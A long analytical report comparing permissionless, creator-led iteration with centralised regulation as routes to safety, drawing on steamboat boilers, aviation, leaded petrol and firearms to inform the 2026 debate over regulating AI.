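# What the history of dangerous technologies says about creator-led iteration and centralised control

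## The question and the terms of the comparison

The question is which has made dangerous technologies safer, creator-led iteration or centralised control. Under creator-led iteration, makers release a technology without prior permission, see what goes wrong and change the design. Under centralised control, a single body, usually a state or an international agency, has the sole right to build the technology or to decide who may build it. People now ask the question mostly because of artificial intelligence (AI), and both sides of the AI debate appeal to history.

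In September 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill that, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. He also wants a new federal agency with auditors inside every leading AI laboratory. A day later President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. An op-ed in the Idaho State Journal attacks Khanna's comparison of an AI regulator with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It argues that companies improved cars and smartphones by competing, and that a committee with a veto would have got in the way.

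### From no permission to monopoly

Most real arrangements fall between creator-led iteration and centralised control. Writing a program and putting it on a website is one of the purest everyday examples of creator-led iteration, because people today do it without first asking an official for permission.

A company that sells desk toys in the United States usually needs no approval either, but injured customers can sue it, and its industry has probably written a voluntary safety standard that it would be unwise to ignore. Federal law requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule whenever compliance would adequately reduce the risk and most makers are likely to comply (GovInfo). Private industry drafts most of these standards (Congressional Research Service, 2018), and people disagree about whether they suffice. *Voluntary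 standards treat as voluntary at your own risk* (Retail Consumer Products Law, 2020) describes a dispute over small rare-earth magnets, which children swallow.

Under licensing, an independent regulator, rather than the maker, decides whether a product can be sold. A drug company cannot market a drug in the United States until the FDA has reviewed the evidence. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) recounts that Congress tightened that review in 1962, and that critics have complained ever since of a "drug lag", in which patients wait for useful medicines in the name of safety. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, supports the complaint with figures. The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025 and 50 in 2024, about as many as a decade ago, while the number of drugs in testing rose from around 11,000 a year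 before the pandemic to more than 14,000. Flat approvals could reflect a slow regulator or more weak candidates in testing, so the figures alone don't establish much.

Licensing of this sort is a form of shared oversight, in which makers keep designing while an independent body sets minimum standards, inspects or investigates accidents. Shared oversight gradually becomes control by a single authority when the regulator decides who may work on the technology at all, not just whether a given product passes. The most centralised arrangement is a monopoly, as with nuclear warheads, where the state commissions all its warheads and no firm may build one for its own purposes.

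A technology can also move along this range over time. The internet grew out of ARPAnet, a US government network. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), written at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, the technology policy scholar Adam Thierer quotes a 1982 handbook that warned MIT students against sending commercial or political messages over the network. He writes that the rules barred all commercial use until 1989. Both camps can therefore cite the internet in their favour, depending on which decade they choose.

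### Products and uses, makers and users

The Idaho op-ed argues that government made rules for conduct on the road and held reckless drivers responsible, but never took control of the automobile itself. It is useful to distinguish rules about use, such as speed limits, from rules about the product, such as brake standards. But the op-ed is mistaken about the automobile, because federal officials have regulated it too since the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave them the power to set safety standards for new vehicles. The Consumer Product Safety Act, in the text on GovInfo, excludes cars from the CPSC's remit and uses the 1966 law's definition of a motor vehicle.

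It also matters whether a rule binds users, as a driving licence does, or makers, as a crash standard does. Makers can change every future copy of a design, whereas most users can change only their own behaviour. When users can rebuild what they have bought, they become makers themselves, and a rule that binds only the original manufacturer is much less effective.

### Malfunction, misuse and diffuse harm

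A car can cause three kinds of harm. If its brakes fail on a hill, the harm comes from malfunction, because the technology fails to do what its maker intended. If a driver steers a working car into a crowd, the harm comes from misuse, because a user uses a working technology to harm others. The exhaust of millions of cars, all running as designed, shortens lives across a city over decades. This is diffuse harm, which is spread over so many people or years that no single event reveals its cause.

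The same design can do well against one kind of harm and badly against another. Better brakes protect the driver but don't protect a crowd from someone who drives into it deliberately, and reliable steering helps that attacker as much as any other driver. A catalytic converter cleans the exhaust but doesn't reduce the other two dangers. The claim that cars became safer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which harm is meant.

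Some accidents don't fit these categories well. When a child swallows a magnet, the magnet has worked as intended and nobody has used it to attack anyone. CPSC's *Voluntary Standards* cautions makers that a standard may not cover the "use or misuse" specific to their own design, which seems to include both innocent accidents and hostile acts. For comparing arrangements, it makes more sense to group the swallowed magnet with malfunctions, because the maker can address it by redesigning the product, for instance by selling magnets too weak or too large to do damage.

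### Feedback

Learning from failure depends on feedback, meaning information about failures that reaches someone able to fix the design. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the harm, attribute it to the design rather than to bad luck, and get the information to that person. The person also needs a reason to act, such as a lawsuit, lost customers or an inspection.

Reports of a brake failure usually reach the carmaker, which can then fix the fault. A death from exhaust isn't traced to cars in the first place, because a doctor treating one patient's bad lungs can't tell that traffic damaged them. After an attack with a car, people quickly learn what happened and who did it, but the carmaker has no fault to fix.

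Feedback also comes from processes other than creator-led iteration. Drug trials produce it before sale, among volunteers who have agreed to the risk, and accident investigators produce it afterwards. But regulators don't always act quickly on the information they have. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can generally order a recall only after an administrative hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the company can then challenge the order in federal court.

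### What would count as a solved problem

It is easy to say that a technology "became safe" and harder to say what would show it. A reasonable test has three parts.

Harm per unit of use has to fall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new vehicle makes 10 million trips in a year and kills 100 people, and that ten years later it makes 60 million trips and kills 150. Deaths have risen by half, yet the rate has dropped from 10 per million trips to 2.5. The raw count would suggest a worsening problem and the rate a shrinking one. (For a technology whose worst accident has not happened yet, the rate says very little, which is one reason why past cases can mislead.)

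An investigator also has to work out what caused the fall. Over those ten years, surgeons may have got better at treating the injured, cautious families may have replaced reckless early buyers, and a new standard may have come in. Separating these effects takes records that often don't exist. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* that nobody routinely tracks compliance with voluntary standards, although industry participants generally believe it to be high. If injuries drop after such a standard appears, an investigator will therefore struggle to tell whether the standard caused the drop.

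The final claim, the counterfactual, is that the other arrangement would probably have done worse. Much of the history that people cite in this dispute is weakest on this point. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer says that planes, trains and automobiles were all risky at first and that "only constant trial-and-error innovations (driven by failures)" made them safer. The early risk is hard to dispute, but to defend the word "only", Thierer would have to show that inspectors, mandatory rules and licences contributed nothing. Nobody can rerun history to check, so the comparison has to rely on countries that chose differently, dates on which the law changed, and similar technologies under another arrangement. None of these supports a conclusion stronger than "probably".

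### The case for experiment and the case for approval

"Permissionless innovation", the permissive side's best-known phrase, was already in use among advocates of the internet when Thierer (2016) built a book around it. *Permissionless Innovation* defines it as the notion that experimentation with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default". Under this default, anyone who wants a restriction has to make a compelling case that the invention will do serious harm, and society deals with other problems as they come up. Thierer notes that Vint Cerf, one of the internet's founding engineers, credits permissionless innovation with the network's economic benefits, and Thierer wants to extend the same freedom to physical technologies. Following the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, he argues that people learn safer ways of doing things by making mistakes, and that a society which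 forbids every untested step also loses its chances to reduce the hazards it already has.

This is a default rule, and Thierer says it is "not an absolutist position". In a Technology Liberation Front blog post, *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), he observes that most people who use the phrase mean something like "don't rush to regulate". He grants that precaution might make sense where harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and gives the possession of uranium and bazookas as examples. He counts harms that are improbable, distant or without a clear timeline as cases against precaution. An irreversible catastrophe that is unlikely or years away therefore meets criteria on both sides, and he gives no rule for which should take priority. Much of the dispute over AI concerns risks of that kind.

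In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) makes a more general case for dispersed experiment. He argues that central bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technologies, but that decentralised systems are better at the frontier, where nobody yet knows which idea will work. His main example is Zelenograd, the Soviet answer to Silicon Valley. Government officials directed all the work there, while Californian inventors moved between start-ups that ran many experiments at once. Drawing on Friedrich Hayek, Frey explains that planners could process data well enough but could not gather what people on the spot knew. He also worries about private gatekeepers, and credits US antitrust action against IBM and AT&T with clearing the way for independent software and the web.

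Frey's argument is about innovation and productivity, and he gives no accident rates. Applying it to safety requires assuming that finding a repair is like finding an invention. That seems right when nobody understands a malfunction, since more people trying more things should find the answer sooner. But dispersed search adds little when everybody knows the repair and nobody wants to pay for it.

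The case for prior approval starts from irreversible injuries. People hurt by an early version of a product often never agreed to test it, while the maker profits from its release and usually knows more about it than they do. An approval rule makes the maker produce evidence before the public bears the risk, and it requires tests that a competitive market might skip. The precautionary principle extends this reasoning to threats that science has not fully established. Its classic wording, the Technology Liberation Front notes, comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Thierer, a critic of the principle, says it would hold back an invention until its developers prove that it will do no harm, a standard that no car or medicine could meet.

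Actual proposals tend to require less than that. *A Federal AI Authority*, by Poulos, a congressional candidate in Massachusetts, would put the burden of proof on the developers of the largest AI models. The regulator could refuse a model, but it could also attach conditions, order a staged release or revoke an approval later, so some of the learning would still happen while models were in use.

### Which cases, and why

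This report compares steam boilers, aircraft, internet security, nuclear technology and genetic engineering because these kinds of technology keep coming up in the debate. Defenders of experimentation like to cite transport machines and the internet. Thierer himself makes an exception for uranium, and he finds the case for prudence easier to make in genetic experimentation than in other fields.

The report includes the remaining cases because they are awkward for one side or the other. The harm from leaded petrol was diffuse, so its makers could keep selling a product that worked. Firearms raise the question of what iteration can do about misuse, since a better design also helps someone who means to kill. Rulers who licensed the printing press feared ideas more than injuries. Monopolies and licences shaped the telephone and radio, neither of which is a weapon. Social media companies revise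 their products constantly, while researchers still argue about the harm. Because the cases were picked for fame or awkwardness and not at random, a tally of wins for either side would mean very little.

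## Steam boilers, aircraft and leaded petrol

Private makers kept improving steam boilers, aircraft and leaded petrol for decades. Boilers and aircraft became far safer, but leaded petrol, though it worked well in engines, poisoned people for as long as it was sold. Outside bodies also worked on boilers and aircraft, and the records only partly show how much of the improvement came from them.

### Why boilers burst

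Steam pushes outwards on the wall of a boiler. If the boiler is a cylinder, the stress in the metal equals the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the wall's thickness. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the typical boiler on the Mississippi and its tributaries as 42 inches across, with wrought-iron plate a quarter of an inch thick. At 110 pounds per square inch, the stress is 110 × 42 ÷ 0.5, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. Good iron could bear several times as much, but corroded, badly made or overheated iron sometimes could not.

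Overheating explains why most boat explosions happened at or near the dock. Crews kept the fire burning during a stop because raising steam again took time. But the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level sank, the fire heated metal with no water behind it, and the metal weakened. River engineers knew that low water in the boiler and explosions were linked, but they didn't know why. One popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. Many of the men in charge had little training. According to *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019), anyone who claimed to understand a boiler could get a job running one.

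The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, offered a silver medal in 1827 for a way to make boiler explosions less likely, but nobody won it. The institute wanted to run experiments but had no money for them until 1830, when a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, then agreed to pay for a programme costing about $1,500. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this the first federal money for private research. Ingham's investigators had already asked steamboat owners about the explosions, but the owners refused to help and said the explosions were none of the government's business.

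The institute's team built a glass boiler and an iron one, and burst others in an abandoned quarry. The team found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, contrary to a leading theory that the water would flash into steam and blow the boiler apart. It also found that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. The team then tested the alloy plugs that French law required, which were meant to melt as a warning when a boiler got too hot. Steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy and made the plugs unreliable, so the team's leader, Alexander Dallas Bache, enclosed the alloy in a tube.

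Any boilermaker could have used these results, but none had much reason to fund the research alone. The results also spread slowly. Langlois and colleagues report that only 500 copies of the study existed besides the version in the institute's journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from the study.

### The laws of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law within months. The death toll is uncertain. White gives 81 deaths and Langlois and colleagues give 151, while Invention & Technology reports more than 300 people aboard and 117 survivors.

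The law required an inspection of each boiler twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria. An inspector's only pay for the work was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection, so a strict inspector probably put his own income at risk. Looking at a boiler also revealed little about its strength. According to Invention & Technology, an inspector who found a fault had almost no means of stopping the boat. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

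The act the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852 was much more specific. A passenger steamboat could not get its papers without proof that it complied. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with cold water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. (Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test leaks or splits without doing much damage.) The act allowed 110 pounds per square inch for a new 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch plate, and inspectors had to rate other high-pressure boilers by their strength relative to that standard. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. Boats also needed a water supply that worked "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which addressed the danger at the dock.

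Boilermakers had already met that last requirement with a separate pump, which rivermen called the "doctor", that fed the boiler even while the boat stood still. The pump had come into wide use in the years before 1852, and glass water gauges were also spreading by then. So the makers developed the improvements, and the law pushed owners who had not yet adopted them to do so.

Federal inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. According to the Waterways Journal, local boards could question witnesses under oath after an accident, and tampering with a safety valve could bring 18 months in prison. Some owners supported regulation. Owners on the western rivers wanted the government to pay for inspections, and steamboat owners and other businessmen pushed for the licences. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have spared owners from competing with rivals who hired cheap, unqualified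 men.

### How much the laws helped

The historian John Burke argued in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that self-interest had failed to protect the public and that increasingly effective federal laws corrected this failure. Langlois and colleagues tested this claim using new estimates of traffic on the western rivers. The totals below come from multiplying their yearly accident rates by their mileage figures. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

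| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per year | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | 90 | about 940 | 67 | 27 |
| 1839–52 | 151 | about 1,560 | 111 | 9 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | about 580 | 72 | 3 |

Between the first two periods, deaths per year rose by about two thirds, but deaths per mile fell by about two thirds, so an individual journey became much safer. A correspondent of Scientific American was right about the count when he later recalled that disasters before 1852 had been "constantly on the increase". Langlois and colleagues note that, in deaths per mile, boiler explosions were about as dangerous as cars were for most of the twentieth century.

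This is good evidence for creator-led iteration. The 1838 law had no measurable effect, so something else was making boilers safer, most likely better machinery. Concentrated ownership may have helped too, since an owner with few partners has more reason to supervise the crew. But the federal government had paid for the best research on the subject, so makers were not working entirely alone in the years before 1852.

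The 1852 law reduced explosions. Holding time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board constant, Langlois and colleagues found that the law was associated with a drop of about 65 per cent in explosions per mile. When they reran the model as if the law had started in 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared, as it should if the law was responsible. They also projected the earlier trend forward, which gave about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that happened. The gap was widest in 1853 and had narrowed a good deal by 1860, which suggests that the law mainly brought forward improvements that would have come anyway, though it saved hundreds of lives in the meantime.

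Langlois and colleagues' figures show no clear fall in the explosion rate in the three years after the Commissioner's report of 1849, then a drop of more than 70 per cent in 1853, the first full year of the new law. This gives little support to their suggestion that federal research may have done more for safety than the regulations did.

The paper by Langlois and colleagues is a first draft with only eight years of data after the law, and it covers only explosions on the western rivers. According to an Encyclopedia.com entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act, far more than the 238 deaths that the draft's figures imply for all of 1852. The larger number covers more waters and may include fires and collisions. A better test would compare passenger boats with freight boats, which stayed under the old inspection system for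 years, but the paper doesn't do this.

Inspectors could also be incompetent. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, an engineer complained that a new administration had replaced good supervising inspectors with political appointees. He wrote that neither of the appointees in two districts could stop an engine "to save their lives".

### Insurers and the boiler code

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers in factories, but insurers inspected some of these. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. Britain had similar firms, and Edward Marten, the chief engineer of one of them, published *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* in 1872. An insurer loses money when a boiler it has insured explodes, so it has a reason to find out why and to demand repairs. However, it has no power over an owner who doesn't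 buy insurance.

Manufacturers eventually asked for common rules themselves. *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (Meier, 1903) describes how a committee of the American Boiler Manufacturers' Association met the federal steamboat inspectors to press for changes. Two years later a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state wrote its own boiler rules. Meier went on to lead the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which set up a committee in 1911 to draft a uniform code. The society issued the code in 1915, as its 1914 edition, and states and cities then made it law. This shared oversight suited makers, who would otherwise have had to build to a different standard in each state.

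In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, the computer scientist Leveson (1994) pointed out that high-pressure engines spread before anyone understood why they failed, and that accidents rose until science and engineering caught up. She thought software was going the same way, since engineers were building systems too complex for them to fully understand. Her parallel gives a reason to fund research early, but it doesn't show that the research will always catch up. Boilers were a favourable case, because one team with a modest grant could learn most of what it needed by bursting a few in a quarry.

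### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that AI will become safe the way jet engines did. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he added that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on it without testing it, and that it took "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering" to make airliners as safe as they are. TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

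LeCun has drawn different conclusions about regulation from the comparison with aircraft. Gizmodo reported him saying that restricting AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before they were invented. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a later event, reports that he credited aircraft safety to both engineering and regulation.

Aviation's history fits the later version better. The US government began certifying aircraft and licensing pilots under a 1926 law, more than a decade before the first jet flew. Regulators therefore already had the power to ground aircraft when jets arrived, although rules specific to jets could only come afterwards.

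The earliest part of the story does support LeCun. Wilbur and Orville Wright were careful without a regulator. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a crash, so they spent years learning to control a glider before adding a motor. They sometimes flew it from the ground like a kite, and when they rode it themselves they stayed low, over soft sand. They also had to discover most of what they needed by experiment, because the published tables of aerodynamic data were wrong. But they were mainly risking their own lives, and they could see a mistake within seconds. Both changed once airlines carried passengers in aircraft that could take years to develop a fault.

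The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had such a fault. It went into service in 1952, and in January 1954 one broke up in flight near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline withdrew its Comets, and engineers made dozens of modifications aimed at every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March. In April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The modifications had failed because nobody had yet found the defect.

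British government scientists at Farnborough then put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure thousands of times to simulate repeated flights. The fuselage cracked at the corner of an opening in the cabin, which showed that the cause was metal fatigue, not the engines. A public inquiry published the findings, so de Havilland's competitors could learn from them too. De Havilland still had to design a stronger fuselage, but a state laboratory ran the decisive test.

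Investigating accidents and circulating the findings have since become routine. The investigation division of Australia's Department of Civil Aviation, for example, issued a regular bulletin. One issue of the *Aviation Safety Digest* (1963) covers a ground collision, a fatal bout of low-level aerobatics and a successful night ditching. Regulators also turned lessons into design rules. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Airplane Airworthiness* (1953) changed the landing loads that US transport aircraft had to withstand and standardised parts of the cockpit.

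People can learn the same lessons from near misses, without the deaths, provided that pilots report them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United crew had made the same mistake weeks before and told their airline, but the warning never reached TWA. Partly in response, the US set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to send their reports to the agency that can punish them. US regulators also ordered airlines to fit a device that warns a crew when the ground is too close. Don Bateman, a private engineer, had already developed it, much as the "doctor" pump existed before the 1852 law in effect required it.

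The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the combination of creator-led iteration and centralised control can fail. Boeing had been revising the 737 since the 1960s, and for this version it fitted larger engines and added software that could push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and the regulator didn't fully understand what the software could do. After the first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, the agency's analysis suggested that many more could follow over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second crash followed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two together killed 346 people. Iteration introduced the hazard, and Boeing and the regulator had feedback from the first crash but did not act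 on it in time to prevent the second.

Flying is still very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. LeCun is right that engineers achieved this over decades of refinement. Nobody can say how much of it they would have achieved without certification and outside investigation, because large airlines have almost always operated under both, and no comparable industry exists without them.

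### How leaded petrol escaped correction

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Drivers could hear the difference. Over the following decades, refiners adjusted the fuel and carmakers built more powerful engines to run on it. Creator-led iteration worked well for everything motorists could notice.

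It also worked, up to a point, for the men who made the additive. Concentrated tetraethyl lead can poison a person through the skin. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died. The deaths were sudden, in one place and from an obvious cause, and newspapers covered them widely. Several cities and states banned the fuel, the seller suspended sales for a time, and manufacturers tightened the handling of the concentrate.

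At a conference that the US Surgeon General called in May 1925, public health experts warned that car exhaust would spread lead through every city. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) recounts that Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial poisons, argued that year that leaded petrol was a public health hazard. A government panel then spent about seven months examining some 250 men, including drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed, though the panel said that longer exposure might produce different results and asked for more research. This is also a problem for supporters of prior approval, because a public body examined the product early and still allowed it. A few months of tests were unlikely to detect a harm that built up over decades.

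The industry then did most of the follow-up research. Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the company that sold the additive, ran a laboratory that depended on money from lead and car firms, and he dominated the subject for about 40 years. He argued that lead was natural in the human body and harmless below a certain level, and that critics had to prove otherwise. That was very hard because almost everyone already carried lead from paint, pipes, food or exhaust, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. The symptoms, such as high blood pressure or a child's learning difficulties, also have many other causes. Many of the people breathing the exhaust had never bought the fuel, so they couldn't complain as customers.

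Even perfect information might not have been enough. Changing Lanes reports that Midgley had shown that ethanol also stopped knocking, but General Motors couldn't patent it. The company's head, Alfred Sloan, said that America lacked the grain to make enough. Changing Lanes regards this as an excuse for protecting profits, though it may have been partly sincere. Either way, the sellers had to give up their product to fix the problem, because improving it would not have helped.

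An outsider, Clair Patterson, supplied the missing comparison. He was a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had used lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, and lead contamination kept spoiling his samples. In 1965 he argued that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would naturally. He and his colleagues later measured lead in layers of old Greenland snow and found that it had risen steeply in modern times. The oldest layers served as an unexposed baseline, since every living population had been exposed to lead.

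US regulators began to act on leaded petrol in the 1970s, at first largely to protect catalytic converters. Carmakers were fitting these to meet new smog rules, and lead ruins them, so petrol stations had to start selling unleaded fuel. Limits on lead to protect health followed. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely tracking the fall in leaded petrol sales, which made the link much harder to dispute. Other countries took far longer. Algeria, the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Hamilton's warning.

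## Firearms

Guns malfunction by bursting or by firing unintentionally. Makers have nearly eliminated burst barrels, whether or not the law required tests. They have done much worse at preventing misuse, because the reliability, range and speed that honest buyers paid for are just as useful to murderers.

### Burst barrels

Burning powder pushes outwards on a gun barrel as steam does on a boiler, but the pressure is far higher and lasts only a few thousandths of a second. If the metal has a hidden flaw, the barrel can split inches from the shooter's hand. To find such flaws, a proof tester stands behind a barrier and fires a heavier charge than the owner should ever use, then checks the barrel for cracks and bulges and stamps it if it is sound. Modern proof loads typically exceed the highest permitted working pressure by about a quarter to a third. The steamboat act of 1852 applied the same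 idea to boilers, using cold water instead of powder.

London's gunmakers received a royal charter in 1637 that allowed their company to test guns made in and around the city. Birmingham's gunmakers obtained their own proof house through an Act of Parliament in 1813 and paid for it themselves. The Act made it an offence to sell an unproved barrel in England. The makers had commercial reasons to want this, since burst barrels from one cheap rival could damage a whole town's reputation. This was a form of shared oversight, with overseers drawn from the trade itself.

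The United States never adopted compulsory proof. In 1926, at the federal government's request, manufacturers founded the Sporting Arms and Ammunition Manufacturers' Institute (SAAMI). Its voluntary standards set chamber dimensions and the maximum pressure of each type of cartridge, so that one firm's ammunition is safe in another firm's gun. American makers also commonly test their guns with proof loads.

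Burst barrels are now rare in both countries, and nobody has records good enough to show that compulsion worked better. The problem suited creator-led iteration because a burst barrel hurts the customer, the cause is usually plain, and a cheap test catches most weak barrels before sale. Gunmakers got poorer feedback from customers who lived far away. British critics in the eighteenth century complained that the cheap muskets that merchants shipped to West Africa, many of them to buy slaves, often burst. Historians dispute how often this happened, but a buyer there had little chance of suing a Birmingham gunmaker.

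Annual accidental gun deaths of all kinds have also fallen in the United States, from about 2,000 in 1979 to roughly 500 in recent years, while the population grew by about half. Safer guns may explain part of this decline, but fewer Americans now hunt, hunters wear bright orange, and surgeons save more of the wounded.

### Defects without a regulator

When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, it excluded firearms from the agency's authority. A separate federal bureau licenses gunmakers and dealers, but it sets no general safety standard for American-made guns and can't order a recall of guns with a dangerous design. A few states, including California and Massachusetts, require handguns to pass safety tests before dealers can sell them. Elsewhere, an owner who suspects a defect can complain to the maker or sue.

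The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) of 2005 limits those suits by generally barring claims against makers and sellers for harm that results from a third party's crime. It allows claims over a defect in design or manufacture if the owner was using the gun as intended or in a foreseeable way. But if someone fired the gun deliberately while committing a crime, the law treats that person as the sole cause. An officer whose pistol fires in its holster can therefore sue the maker, but a robbery victim usually can't sue the maker for building a pistol that was easy to hide.

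The act has other exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception to sue Remington, whose insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to hold American gunmakers responsible for guns that reached its drug cartels. Lawsuits therefore give makers much less reason to think about misuse than to fix malfunctions.

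### The SIG Sauer P320

The P320 is a pistol that SIG Sauer sells to police forces, soldiers and civilians. Vermont Public's *Jury finds Sig Sauer liable for pistol shooting; awards $2.3M in damages* (2024) cites court records showing sales above 2.5 million. In 2017 testers showed that the pistol could fire when it hit the ground at a particular angle. SAAMI's drop test uses a few fixed positions, so a pistol could pass it and still have this fault. The US Army's tests had already exposed the problem, and SIG Sauer had changed the trigger parts in the military version.

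The Firearm Blog's *$11 Million Verdict In P320 Lawsuit, SIG Sauer Plans To Appeal* describes the anger of civilian owners who learned that the army's version of the P320 had the better trigger. SIG Sauer then offered them a "voluntary upgrade" that replaced the trigger, the striker (the spring-loaded pin that sets off the cartridge) and the sear (the catch that holds the striker back), and added a mechanical disconnector. Insurance Journal's *Jury Finds No Gun Defect, Sides With Sig Sauer* (2026) reports that the company, when it announced the upgrade, said the pistol met all US safety standards. Creator-led iteration produced a repair, but the army, which had its own testing programme, got it first. Civilian owners had to hear about the offer and send in their pistols.

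Other owners have reported a different problem, in which the pistol fires in its holster without anyone touching the trigger. David Cole, a detective in Maine, said that he was walking with both hands on his jacket when his P320 fired and hit him in the leg. According to Insurance Journal, his complaint included almost ten pages of similar reports, nine of them from the Oklahoma highway patrol. SIG Sauer says in *Federal Court of Appeals Orders Dismissal of P320 Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) that the pistol cannot fire without a trigger pull and that no expert, including those the plaintiffs hired, has ever reproduced such a shot.

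Juries have disagreed about whether SIG Sauer should pay damages. A Georgia jury was the first to hold the company liable, in June 2024, awarding an injured man about $2.3 million. *11th Circ. Notes Lack Of Info On Why Gun Fired* (Riggall, 2026) reported that by February 2026 the appeal judges seemed troubled that he had no positive explanation of why the gun fired. A Philadelphia jury awarded $11 million in November 2024, although SIG Sauer told Fortune (2024) that jurors had also found the owner negligent. ASIS International reports that a judge later vacated a penalty against the company. In Massachusetts in 2025, a jury found the design defective but awarded a police officer nothing because he had kept using a pistol he knew was dangerous (*Sig's Terrible 2025 Just Got Worse After Court Decision* (Bearing Arms, 2025) quotes the verdict form).

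The disagreement continued through 2026. In May a Washington court let a class action over the P320 proceed, according to Field (2026), in *Sig Sauer Can't Duck Gun Safety Suit*. In July a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of a similar action, whose plaintiff admitted that his own P320 had never misfired. In August the jury in Cole's case found no defect. In November a New York jury found for Michael Colwell, a police officer whose P320 had fired during a training drill. SIG Sauer said that it would appeal and that P320 cases had produced 26 dismissals or defence verdicts, according to AmmoSight's *Sig Sauer to Seek Post-Trial Relief, Appeal New York P320 Verdict* (2026). New Jersey is still suing to force a recall.

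None of these verdicts established what made the pistol fire. In Colwell's case, the judge barred expert testimony on causation, and SIG Sauer's lawyer said both sides agreed that something had pulled the trigger. Much of the argument was about the pistol's lack of a tabbed trigger, which has a small lever in its face that makes an accidental snag less likely to fire the gun. Whether the shot was a malfunction depends partly on how much careless contact a pistol should withstand without firing. In 2025, New Hampshire, where SIG Sauer is based, passed a law that limits lawsuits over missing safety features of this kind.

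No public inquiry has settled whether the P320 is defective, as one did for the Comet airliner. Police departments have had to judge for themselves, and one Georgia chief withdrew the pistol from his officers, according to Insurance Journal. SIG Sauer may be right that there is no defect. With millions of pistols in use, some people will pull a trigger without realising it and sincerely deny it afterwards. Comparing the P320's rate of unexplained shots with that of similar pistols would help test this, but no federal agency collects those figures for civilians and police.

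### What better guns did for everyone else

A trained soldier with a flintlock musket could fire about three shots a minute. The owner of an ordinary semi-automatic pistol can fire fifteen in a few seconds, and the pistol rarely jams. Armies, police forces and hunters wanted these improvements, and gunmakers competed to supply them.

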